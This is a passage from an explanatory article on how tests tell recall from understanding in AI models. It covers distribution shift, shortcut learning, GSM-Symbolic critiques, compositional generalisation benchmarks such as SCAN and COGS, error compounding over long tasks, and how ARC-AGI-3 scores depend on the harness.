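A lack of causal inference can't explain the base-9 errors either, because those questions contain nothing hidden to infer. Habit is a better explanation because it accounts for the higher scores in bases that programmers use and for the improvement after a few worked examples. That improvement would be surprising if GPT-4 had no usable procedure for carrying at nine. The habit need not be recall of particular sums, since a procedure that always carries at ten would fail in the same way, much as the network that learned addition modulo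 113 couldn't switch to modulo 112.

A model can follow every stated change and still fail to infer a hidden cause. But o4-mini scored 90% on long if-else functions, which suggests that it doesn't have a general inability to do abduction. It did much worse than Claude Sonnet 4 when there were three hidden numbers, but much better on while loops. The models seem to have uneven skill at different kinds of search, rather than one ability that a model either has or lacks.

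### What longer reasoning changes

A model that writes out its steps can state the altered rule, or a value it has inferred, and refer back to it. In 2023 tests, this had mixed effects. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy in base-9 arithmetic from 23.4% to 38.6%, but lowered it in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%. The same instruction lowered its score from 34% to 24% on a task with the compass turned by 90 degrees.

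Models trained to reason at length gain much more, at least on code. On counterfactual questions about while loops, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 63%, compared with 6% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size and family. But on the word problems with the quantity hidden, the reasoning model solved 60.7% and the ordinary one 73.1%. The reasoning model also did worse when the problems stated the quantity, so inferring the hidden quantity wasn't its only difficulty.

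Longer reasoning also makes models contradict themselves less, but it doesn't always help them apply concepts correctly. In Mancoridis and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contradicted its own examples about 2% of the time, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company. Yet R1 failed at 52% of the edits, while V3 failed at 36%.

How a model uses its written reasoning seems to matter, as well as how much it writes. Qwen3, one of the models in Lin and colleagues' study, normally rechecks its reasoning, and in one example it caught a mistake it had made in undoing a change. When the prompt included worked examples in a fixed format, it stopped rechecking and undid the change incorrectly. The strongest models in these comparisons, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, date from the spring of 2025, so the scores probably understate what the best systems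 of late 2026 can do.

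## What do tests under distribution shift show?

In base 9, the answer to a sum changes because the rule for carrying has changed. Researchers also run the opposite test, in which the rule stays the same but surrounding details change, such as the background of a photograph or the names in a word problem. A system that uses the rule should do as well as it did before the change. If its score falls, it may have relied on something that merely accompanied the right answers in training.

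### Three kinds of shift

In an input shift, often called covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each input still indicates the same thing. For example, a clinic that diagnoses flu from patients' temperatures may see more feverish patients, while the share of feverish patients who have flu stays the same.

In a label shift, the labels become more or less common, but each label still produces the same kinds of input. For example, if 90% of patients with flu and 10% of patients without it have a fever, and half of all patients have flu, then 90% of feverish patients have flu. When flu season ends and only 5% of patients have flu, only 32% of feverish patients have it, even though flu causes fever as often as before. The best guess for a feverish patient is then no longer flu.

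The relation between a feature and the label can also change. If people with flu start taking a pill that lowers their temperature before they visit the clinic, a fever may even become a sign that a patient doesn't have flu. Applying the rule "fever means flu" would then lead to wrong diagnoses, but someone who understands how flu causes fever could allow for the pill.

### Coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built an example of a changing relation from images of handwritten digits. The task is to sort the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The researchers labelled each image correctly and then switched a random quarter of the labels, so a system that reads every digit perfectly matches 75% of the labels. They then coloured each image red or green to match its label, with a different proportion of exceptions in each set.

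| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Both pooled | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

Ordinary training pools the examples and reduces the average error. When shape and colour point to different labels in the pooled data, the odds are 0.85 × 0.25 to 0.15 × 0.75 in favour of colour, so colour is right about 65% of the time. The most accurate rule therefore always predicts the label that colour points to, and shape affects only the confidence of the prediction. More data wouldn't help here, although it did with the water birds. The average surprisal per label is 0.61 bits given colour and 0.81 bits given shape, so the colour rule compresses the labels better however many images there are.

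The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in this way was right on 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images. It had probably memorised some examples as well, since no rule based on shape and colour can be expected to beat 85% on new images from the same pool as the training sets. A network given only grey images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In this version, ordinary training gives the wrong answer 90% of the time once the colours reverse.

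The usual check on held-back examples would have missed the mistake. Images held back from the pooled data have the same mix of colours, so the colour rule scores 85% on them and the shape rule 75%. The pooled data look exactly as they would if colour matched the label 85% of the time everywhere, in which case going by colour would be sensible. Colour's reliability varies between the separate training sets while shape's doesn't, but pooling and shuffling the sets destroys this information. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the people who prepared these digits had carefully shuffled them so that the training and test sets contained similar mixes of writers.

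Their own method keeps the training sets apart and minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ + λ × (dRᵉ/dw)²]

Here Rᵉ is the average error on training set e, w is a number that multiplies the network's output, fixed at 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the network relies on colour, less confident answers would reduce its error on the first set, and more confident answers would reduce it on the second. Changing w would therefore reduce the error on each set, which makes the penalty large. If the network relies on shape, the same level of confidence works best on both sets. A network trained this way scored 70.8% on the training sets and 66.9% on the test set. The method only works if the shortcut is more reliable in some training sets than in others. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both sets, the penalty would not have favoured shape.

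A failure on coloured digits can mean different things, depending on how the researchers made the colours misleading. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version with an input shift, in which the label always matches the digit and colour correlates with the label only because of how the researchers selected the images. Colour adds nothing for a network that already reads every digit correctly, so a failure would show that the network being tested hadn't fully learned the shapes. In the original version, even an ideal learner fails if it has only the pooled data.

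### Shortcuts and underspecification

Colour is a shortcut in this task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that many problems of deep learning are symptoms of learning shortcuts. They note related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, so animals, people and machines may all tend to learn shortcuts. Image recognition networks, for example, may rely on surface texture and on the background. People can also add shortcuts deliberately. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes earlier work that added specially designed noise to training images. Networks trained on these images performed very poorly on test data, probably because they had learned the noise instead of the objects.

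Using a shortcut is different from recall. A network that classifies images by colour, for example, can correctly label images it has never seen, as long as colour and label go together as they did in training. A lower score after a shift can therefore come from a wrong rule or from stored answers, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The training data for the coloured digits favour the wrong rule, but other training data can favour neither rule. Suppose that shape and colour each matched the label 85% of the time. A network that used shape and another that used colour would score equally well on held-back images. Accidents of training, such as the random numbers a network starts with, might decide which rule it learned. If colour then matched the label only 15% of the time, the network that used shape would still score 85%, but the one that used colour would drop to 15%. This problem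 is called underspecification, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a general obstacle to trusting such systems. A test under distribution shift can distinguish the two networks only if someone thinks to change the colours.

### When accuracy before and after a shift lies on a line

Many shifts hardly change the ranking of systems. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared a wide range of models on ordinary test data and on data from changed conditions. Models' scores on the two kinds of data were strongly correlated for variants of standard photograph collections, satellite images and photographs of wildlife. The pattern held across network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

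A test under distribution shift does little to separate systems that understand from systems that don't if scores before the shift closely predict scores after it. Suppose that systems scoring 80% before a shift usually score 60% after it, and that those scoring 90% usually score 75%. A drop from 90% to 75% is then typical, and may only mean that the new images are harder. A system that dropped from 90% to 85% would be more interesting, because it must have learned something that others starting at 90% had not. The close relationship between the scores doesn't show that the systems understand the domain either, since they may all rely on the same shortcut.

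The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of photographs and for a tissue classification task. The coloured digits are an extreme exception. Classifying them by colour instead of shape raises the score on the pooled data from 75% to 85% but lowers the score on the test set from 75% to 10%, so someone who chose the network with the best score on the pooled data would get the one with the worst test score. Tests reveal much more about what a system has learned when the shift breaks a shortcut than when it makes every example somewhat harder.

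### New names and numbers in school mathematics

A word problem also has surface features that shouldn't affect how to solve it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps to the solution. They also made versions with an added clause that was meant to be irrelevant. They tested 25 models, and these are some of the scores:

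| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in the problems lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data, and that the models match reasoning patterns from that data instead of reasoning logically. But GPT-4o lost almost no accuracy, so even in 2024 the drop didn't affect every model.

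Many of the smaller drops could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original problems as exact and tested whether the scores on the new versions differed from it. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, object that the original score is itself an estimate, based on only 100 questions. For a score of 88%, the margin of error is about 6.4 points either way, and Phi-3.5-mini's drop was 5.9. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions. They reply that a system that truly understood a question would get every version of it right, so its results should hardly vary. Gemma2-9b sometimes solved a problem but failed when only the names in it were changed.

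Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that compares each original problem with its own variants. Only eight models showed a significant change. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

Larger numbers don't seem to explain Gemma2-9b's drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in its written answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the score by only about two points, but it fell by eight. Długosz and colleagues also ruled out larger numbers as the cause for this model, and found that the drop disappeared when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt. They suggest that Gemma2-9b and one other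 model were reproducing patterns from their training data. For most of the rest, their evidence suggests trouble with arithmetic or with the format of the prompt. All 20 models they tested have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

### Is the irrelevant clause really irrelevant?

The added clauses caused much larger drops in accuracy, which chance can't explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Most models did no better when shown eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem without distracting clauses.

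*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, offers a more charitable explanation. People rarely mention a number in a school problem unless it matters, so a model may reasonably treat the number as relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, wrote new ones for the post. With these clauses added, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost about as much accuracy as the models in the original study. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant. On those, the three models' scores fell by at most two points, too little to distinguish from no change.

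The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe leading models. But the drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, which was in the original study, so the result reflects the clauses more than progress since 2024.

The sorting may also have removed clauses that are clear to people but confuse language models. One discarded clause mentioned last month's sale price, which most people would ignore when working out today's bill. In the original study, o1-preview misused a similar clause when calculating what a customer should pay now. The clause mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and the model took 10% off. If GPT-5.5 tended to discard clauses that models misuse, the drop would disappear whether or not those clauses were ambiguous. A more lenient sorting by Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses and also left no detectable drop, which makes this explanation less likely.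 But the stricter set had only 117 questions, so a drop of a few points could have gone undetected.

### Written reasoning on unfamiliar strings

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied whether step-by-step reasoning works under conditions that differ from those in training. They trained transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly what the networks had seen. The networks learned to apply two operations to strings of letters and to write out each step. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

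In tests by Zhao and colleagues, networks got every chain of steps right when the test used the same operations as the training, and none right when it used an operation they had never seen. The second result is weak evidence about understanding, because training on one operation gives a network no information about what the name of the other stands for. Zhao and colleagues fixed the failure with further training in which unseen cases made up about 0.015% of the data.

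String length is a fairer test, because both operations work the same way on a string of any length. Networks trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four, so they had not learned the general operation.

Correct answers didn't always come with correct steps either. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to apply the operations in one order, then told it to use the other. APPLE becomes CCYRN in either order, and the network's final answers were all correct, but its written steps were all wrong, apparently because it still followed the order used in training.

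Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem that limits the average error after a shift:

error after shift ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible error on one question. Δ measures how far the test questions differ from the training questions, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The theorem sets only an upper limit on error, so it doesn't predict the failures. When every test string has a length that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. That is more than the largest possible error, so any result, including a perfect score, is consistent with the theorem.

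The smallest of these networks had 62,000 parameters, which makes it a poor stand-in for a commercial model, but size doesn't seem to fully explain the results. Zhao and colleagues saw similar failures in networks of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the same tasks. A stronger objection is that the training was narrow. Training only on four-letter strings provides no evidence that the operations work at other lengths, whereas the text used to train a large language model contains words of many lengths. The experiments show that written steps don't make up for narrow training, but not that the reasoning of broadly trained models is a mirage.

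### When nobody knows what the model has seen

A test involves a shift only if its questions differ from the training data, which developers of the leading language models rarely disclose. A high score on unusual questions may mean that the model can handle a shift, or that its training data contained similar questions. This uncertainty also makes theories hard to test. Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that written reasoning works on problems near the training data and fails on problems far from it. If researchers judge that distance by the score, counting every success as "near" and every failure as "far", no result could contradict the hypothesis.

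Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and before fine-tuning the larger models they checked that the models gave random answers to the letter tasks. This makes it unlikely that the models had already learned the tasks, but this approach limits the experiment to an artificial skill that the researchers have just taught. Researchers can also search the training data for test questions when they have access to it, although finding no exact copy doesn't rule out similar questions.

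A test may stop measuring distribution shift once models have been trained on similar problems. The GSM-Symbolic problems have been public since 2024, and a developer can generate thousands more in the same style, so recent models may have been trained on problems with changed names and numbers. The 2026 rerun used newly written clauses, but added them to problems from the published set.

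## What do tests on new combinations show?

A test can use only familiar words and rules but combine them in new ways. Suppose a robot obeys commands that pair one of 20 actions, such as "jump", with one of 20 modifiers, such as "twice". A robot that relies on recall needs a list of all 400 commands, while one that has learned what each word does needs to know only 40 words and how to combine them. If each command has two modifiers, the list grows to 8,000 commands, but there are still only 40 words to learn.

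Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. A memorised list of training examples has no entry for a new combination, and unknown words can't explain a failure because every word appeared in training. These tests therefore distinguish recall from the use of rules more sharply than most tests do.

A combination can be new in several ways. It may pair familiar words for the first time, as "jump twice" does for a robot trained on "jump" and "walk twice". It may be longer than anything in training. Or it may nest phrases more deeply, as "Emma said that Noah thought that the cat slept" does for a system trained on sentences with only one "that". People also lose track of very long or deeply nested sentences, so failure on a new pairing is the strongest sign that a system relies on recall rather than understanding.

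### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a set of 20,910 commands called SCAN. The task is to translate each command into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. They trained many recurrent networks, an older design that reads a command one word at a time, and held back different commands for testing. These are the best scores for each test:

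| Commands held back for the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every combination containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every combination containing "jump" | 1.2% |

Networks that learned "jump" only by itself, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations, almost never got "jump twice" right. The random test alone would have suggested that the networks had learned the rules, because one network scored about 93% on it after training on only 4% of the commands.

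"Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in many contexts. Even so, one network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". Someone who understood the longer command would almost certainly get the shorter one right.

Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the "jump" test may be too hard for a network, since the training data contain no evidence that "jump" behaves like "walk". They added combinations containing "jump" to the training data. With eight added, the score on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The network could generalise, but it needed far more examples than a learner using a rule would.

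*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, published the same year, Loula and colleagues avoided the problem of a word seen only in isolation by testing new arrangements of well-practised words, such as "jump around right". They found more generalisation than earlier tests had, but still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules.

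### New sentences and their meanings

Kim and Linzen applied the same idea to English sentences in *COGS* (2020), where the task is to translate a sentence into a logical formula for its meaning. In one test, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as the object of a verb, and the network must then interpret sentences in which they are the subject. Transformers and recurrent networks were more accurate on new words in familiar structures than on new structures.

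Part of the difficulty came from the way the test represents meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the formulas had a large effect on the scores. The way the formulas number words suggests how this could happen. In the formula for "A balloon was drawn by Emma", the balloon is x₁ and the drawing is x₃, because those are the words' positions, counting from zero. A longer sentence may need a number that the network has rarely written, so the network could get the formula wrong even if it understood the sentence.

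### Practice in many invented languages

In 2023, a standard transformer with ordinary training still got 99.27% of SCAN's "jump" commands wrong. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reduced this error rate to 0.22% by changing the training. The network practised on a long series of small tasks, and the meanings of words changed from task to task. Remembering earlier meanings did not help, so the network had to learn to work out meanings from each task's examples.

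They also compared this kind of training directly with people. For this they used a transformer with 1.4 million parameters and 100,000 practice tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules. The test was an invented language whose outputs are rows of coloured circles:

- "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue.
- "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

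"Kiki" evidently swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. After studying 14 examples, 25 people got exactly the right answer for 80.7% of new instructions, and the network did so for 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%.

The match is close partly because Lake and Baroni added wrong answers to the training data, of the kinds people give and at about the rate people give them. When the same network gave its most probable answer instead of sampling from its probabilities, it got every instruction right.

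The improvement had limits. On COGS, errors with new words and word combinations fell from 6.08% to 0.87%, but the network got every answer wrong on the three kinds of new sentence structure. It also got every answer wrong on the SCAN commands that need longer action sequences. It had learned to use new words in the ways it had practised, but not to build the longer or more complex structures these tests required.

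### Does this answer Fodor and Pylyshyn?

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack the systematicity of human thought, meaning that people who can understand one thought can also understand related ones. For instance, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They concluded that networks are poor models of the human mind.

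Lake and Baroni's transformer shows that a network can be systematic without built-in rules of grammar, at least with new pairings. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a second case, in which networks trained on many related tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from their examples. Like people, these networks did better when examples of the same kind came in blocks.

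A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that their argument was about why people are systematic, not whether a machine could be trained to behave that way. Lake and Baroni agree that the network's ability came from its training data rather than its design. The same design failed on "jump" after ordinary training. Lake and Baroni suggest that children also improve with practice, but they don't claim children learn by practising on thousands of invented grammars.

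People are also less systematic than the argument suggests. They got almost a fifth of the instructions wrong, and about a quarter of their errors came from giving one circle for each word, as if "fep" were another colour. The dispute over the mind therefore remains open. Whether a machine understands a domain doesn't depend on that dispute, because a network that learned a rule through unusual training still has the rule.

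### Multiplying long numbers

Long multiplication combines a few simple operations many times. To multiply 49 by 7, one works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, drew such calculations as graphs, with an arrow from each result to the steps that use it. They could then measure how deep a calculation was and check whether parts of it had appeared in training.

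GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. To test whether more training would help, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on written steps, and continuing to train it long after it had mastered the training sizes did not lead to grokking.

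The researchers suggest that the models matched parts of a problem to parts they had seen in training. The partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data significantly more often than those behind wrong answers. The models also picked up patterns that give part of the answer with little computation. For example, the last digit of 347 × 268 depends only on 7 × 8, while the hundreds digit depends on all six digits.

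Nearly all of the models' early steps were correct, but the share of steps that were correct and relied only on correct earlier steps fell towards zero in the deepest parts of the graph. Faulty steps were more often correct operations on wrong inputs than new mistakes. Yet when GPT-3 correctly answered four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size absent from its training, 82.3% of those answers came with at least one error in the written steps. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised some products.

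The link between familiar fragments and correct answers is only a correlation, and Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' activations. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) later looked inside a transformer that had learned multi-digit multiplication through implicit chain of thought, a method that starts with written steps and gradually removes them. It had learned to combine the distant digits that each part of the answer depends on. Standard training does not encourage this, so the earlier failures seem to result more from the training method than from limits on what transformers can compute.

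### Small errors over many steps

Even a system with the right rule can fail on a long problem because it makes occasional slips. If each step is correct with probability p, and any error is fatal, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% it is 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which a system succeeds half the time:

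H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. This small gain in accuracy would barely show on a test of short problems, but it makes tasks ten times as long possible.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the system never corrects itself. Dziri and colleagues also analysed a system that makes an error with probability ε at each step and recovers from an earlier one with probability c. In the simplest version, its chance of being right after many steps settles at c/(c + ε). With a 1% chance of error and a 9% chance of recovery, it levels off at 90% however long the task is. They assumed that recovery would be rare because it would happen only by luck, but a model that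 checks its work can recover more often.

To separate mistakes in carrying out a plan from poor planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them at each turn which word's number to add to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. Its accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because of its earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier turns, models became more likely to make mistakes later.

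Reasoning models didn't have this second problem, and writing out their working let them do many more steps in a single turn. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Failure on a long task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the rule, unless the model also fails on short tasks that need the same operations.

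A model that can run a program needs only to write the instruction to multiply, and the computer does the arithmetic. A correct answer then shows that the model chose the right procedure, but not that the network could carry it out.

### How much must training cover?

A command with new wording can produce the same actions as one the network saw in training. In SCAN, for example, "jump and jump" produces the same actions as "jump twice". Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that such duplicates can make networks look more capable than they are.

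Researchers trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters. Some transformers learned only from final results, and others also learned from the result of each step. When the operations were six random letter codes, no two sequences had the same overall effect. In this case, the transformers trained only on final results got every new sequence wrong, even with just two operations, while those also trained on the result of each step got nearly all of them right.

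With more ordinary operations, networks trained on final results often did well, because different sequences can have the same effect. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as doing the two in reverse order. Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences that gave the same output on at least 1% of strings. The networks scored 4% when no group appeared in both training and test, and 70% when every test sequence shared a group with a training sequence.

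Pruthi and colleagues found the same effect in a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to predict the output of computer programs. The model improved substantially when the practice programs included other versions of the functions in the test, and only slightly when they didn't. They warn that many earlier successes may be artefacts of how researchers chose their tests. Training on steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because networks trained that way also did worse when an operation appeared in positions that were rare in training.

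Larger models and more data can help with new combinations if the training data is varied enough. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that scaling up both was enough for a standard network to generalise, as long as the training data sufficiently covered the range of tasks. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that image models' accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations. More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but more concepts and more combinations helped. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of training images, image generators did better when the images covered more combinations of colour and shape than when there were more images of each combination.

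These findings are compatible, because a larger dataset usually contains more variety. But a network may need to see only a small share of the possible combinations. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) found that robots could do well on unseen sequences of subtasks if training covered the pairs of subtasks. Suppose a job has three stages with ten options each, which makes 1,000 possible jobs. A well-chosen set of 100 jobs includes every pair of options from different stages, so a robot might learn all 1,000 from those 100.

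Other studies suggest limits. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) calculates how much data a network needs if it generalises only by noticing that different inputs lead to the same intermediate result. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by between four and almost six, and a larger model doesn't reduce this. Chance also affects results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained hundreds of copies of the same networks on additions of up to 35 digits, with different random starting points. Their scores on 40-digit additions varied widely, so testing a single trained network doesn't reliably show what its design can learn.

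### Puzzles with new rules

In the ARC-AGI tests, the rule itself is new. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to another grid. The puzzles draw on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, but combine them in unfamiliar ways. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training.

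CompressARC, an entry in the 2025 competition, had no earlier training and looked for a short description of each puzzle. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, reports that it scored 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 but about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize still called ARC-AGI-2 undefeated after the competition, which strictly limited entrants' computing power.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve every game, while the leading models of the time scored below 1%.

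An early experiment showed how much outside help can distort such scores. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a custom, hand-built harness, the software that connects a model to a task. It scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The understanding of the first game was evidently in the harness, so ARC Prize's official tests did not allow harnesses built for particular games.

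### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A general harness can also lower a model's score. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves from long games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

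ARC Prize now reports results for both arrangements. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter also preserves hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives these scores on games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
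|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is on that harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large rise from Sol's 7.8%.

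The Provider Adapter contains no solutions and works the same way in every game, unlike the handmade harness, which worked for only one. A player who keeps forgetting what they have worked out will score badly even if they understood it at the time. The 99.9% is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can discover rules, because the 62.7% also depends on how well it records them in notes. Preserved reasoning may not explain the whole difference, since it was just as striking with the reasoning effort set to none.

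Astra also learned quickly. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its notes in the Standard harness included shorthand such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models. They are promising evidence of an internal model, but ARC Prize doesn't report altering them to see whether Astra's moves changed to match. Beckmann and colleagues did a similar test when they changed the taxi's location as represented inside their network.

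ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal. A player can therefore learn a rule from very few trials, which is much harder when outcomes vary by chance or nobody has decided what counts as winning.

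## How should a test be built to tell the two apart?

A player in an ARC-AGI-3 game can find out what a button does by pressing it. Many systems instead learn from records of what happened while something else was in control, and those records may never show a cause acting by itself. A room with a thermostat is an example simple enough to work through by hand, and it shows which questions reveal what such a system has learned.

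### A heater that only came on in the cold

Let T be the temperature of the room, O the temperature outside and H the heater, which is 1 when on and 0 when off. An hour later, the temperature of the room is

T′ = T + 0.1(O − T) + 2H

Each hour, the room drifts a tenth of the way towards the outdoor temperature, and the heater adds 2 degrees if it is on. In all the training logs, a thermostat had the heater on exactly when the room was below 18 degrees. A system trained on these logs could learn the heater rule, "the heater warms the room", or the cold-room rule, "rooms below 18 degrees warm themselves by 2 degrees". Both rules make the same prediction for every hour in the logs, so more logs from the same thermostat wouldn't help tell them apart.

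Now suppose someone forces the heater on when the room is at 20 degrees and it is 10 degrees outside. The room loses 1 degree to the outdoors. The heater rule predicts 21 degrees, while the cold-room rule predicts 19, because the room isn't cold. The table below adds other questions and a third system, a lookup table that returns the logged result for the nearest pair of indoor and outdoor temperatures. The logs cover outdoor temperatures from 0 to 15 degrees.

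| Inside | Outside | Heater | Lookup table | Cold-room rule | Heater rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | Thermostat in control | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 20 | 10 | Forced on | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| 16 | 6 | Forced off | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| 16 | 6 | Forced on | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 20 | −10 | Thermostat in control | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| 16 | 6 | A second, identical heater also on | 17 | 17 | 19 |

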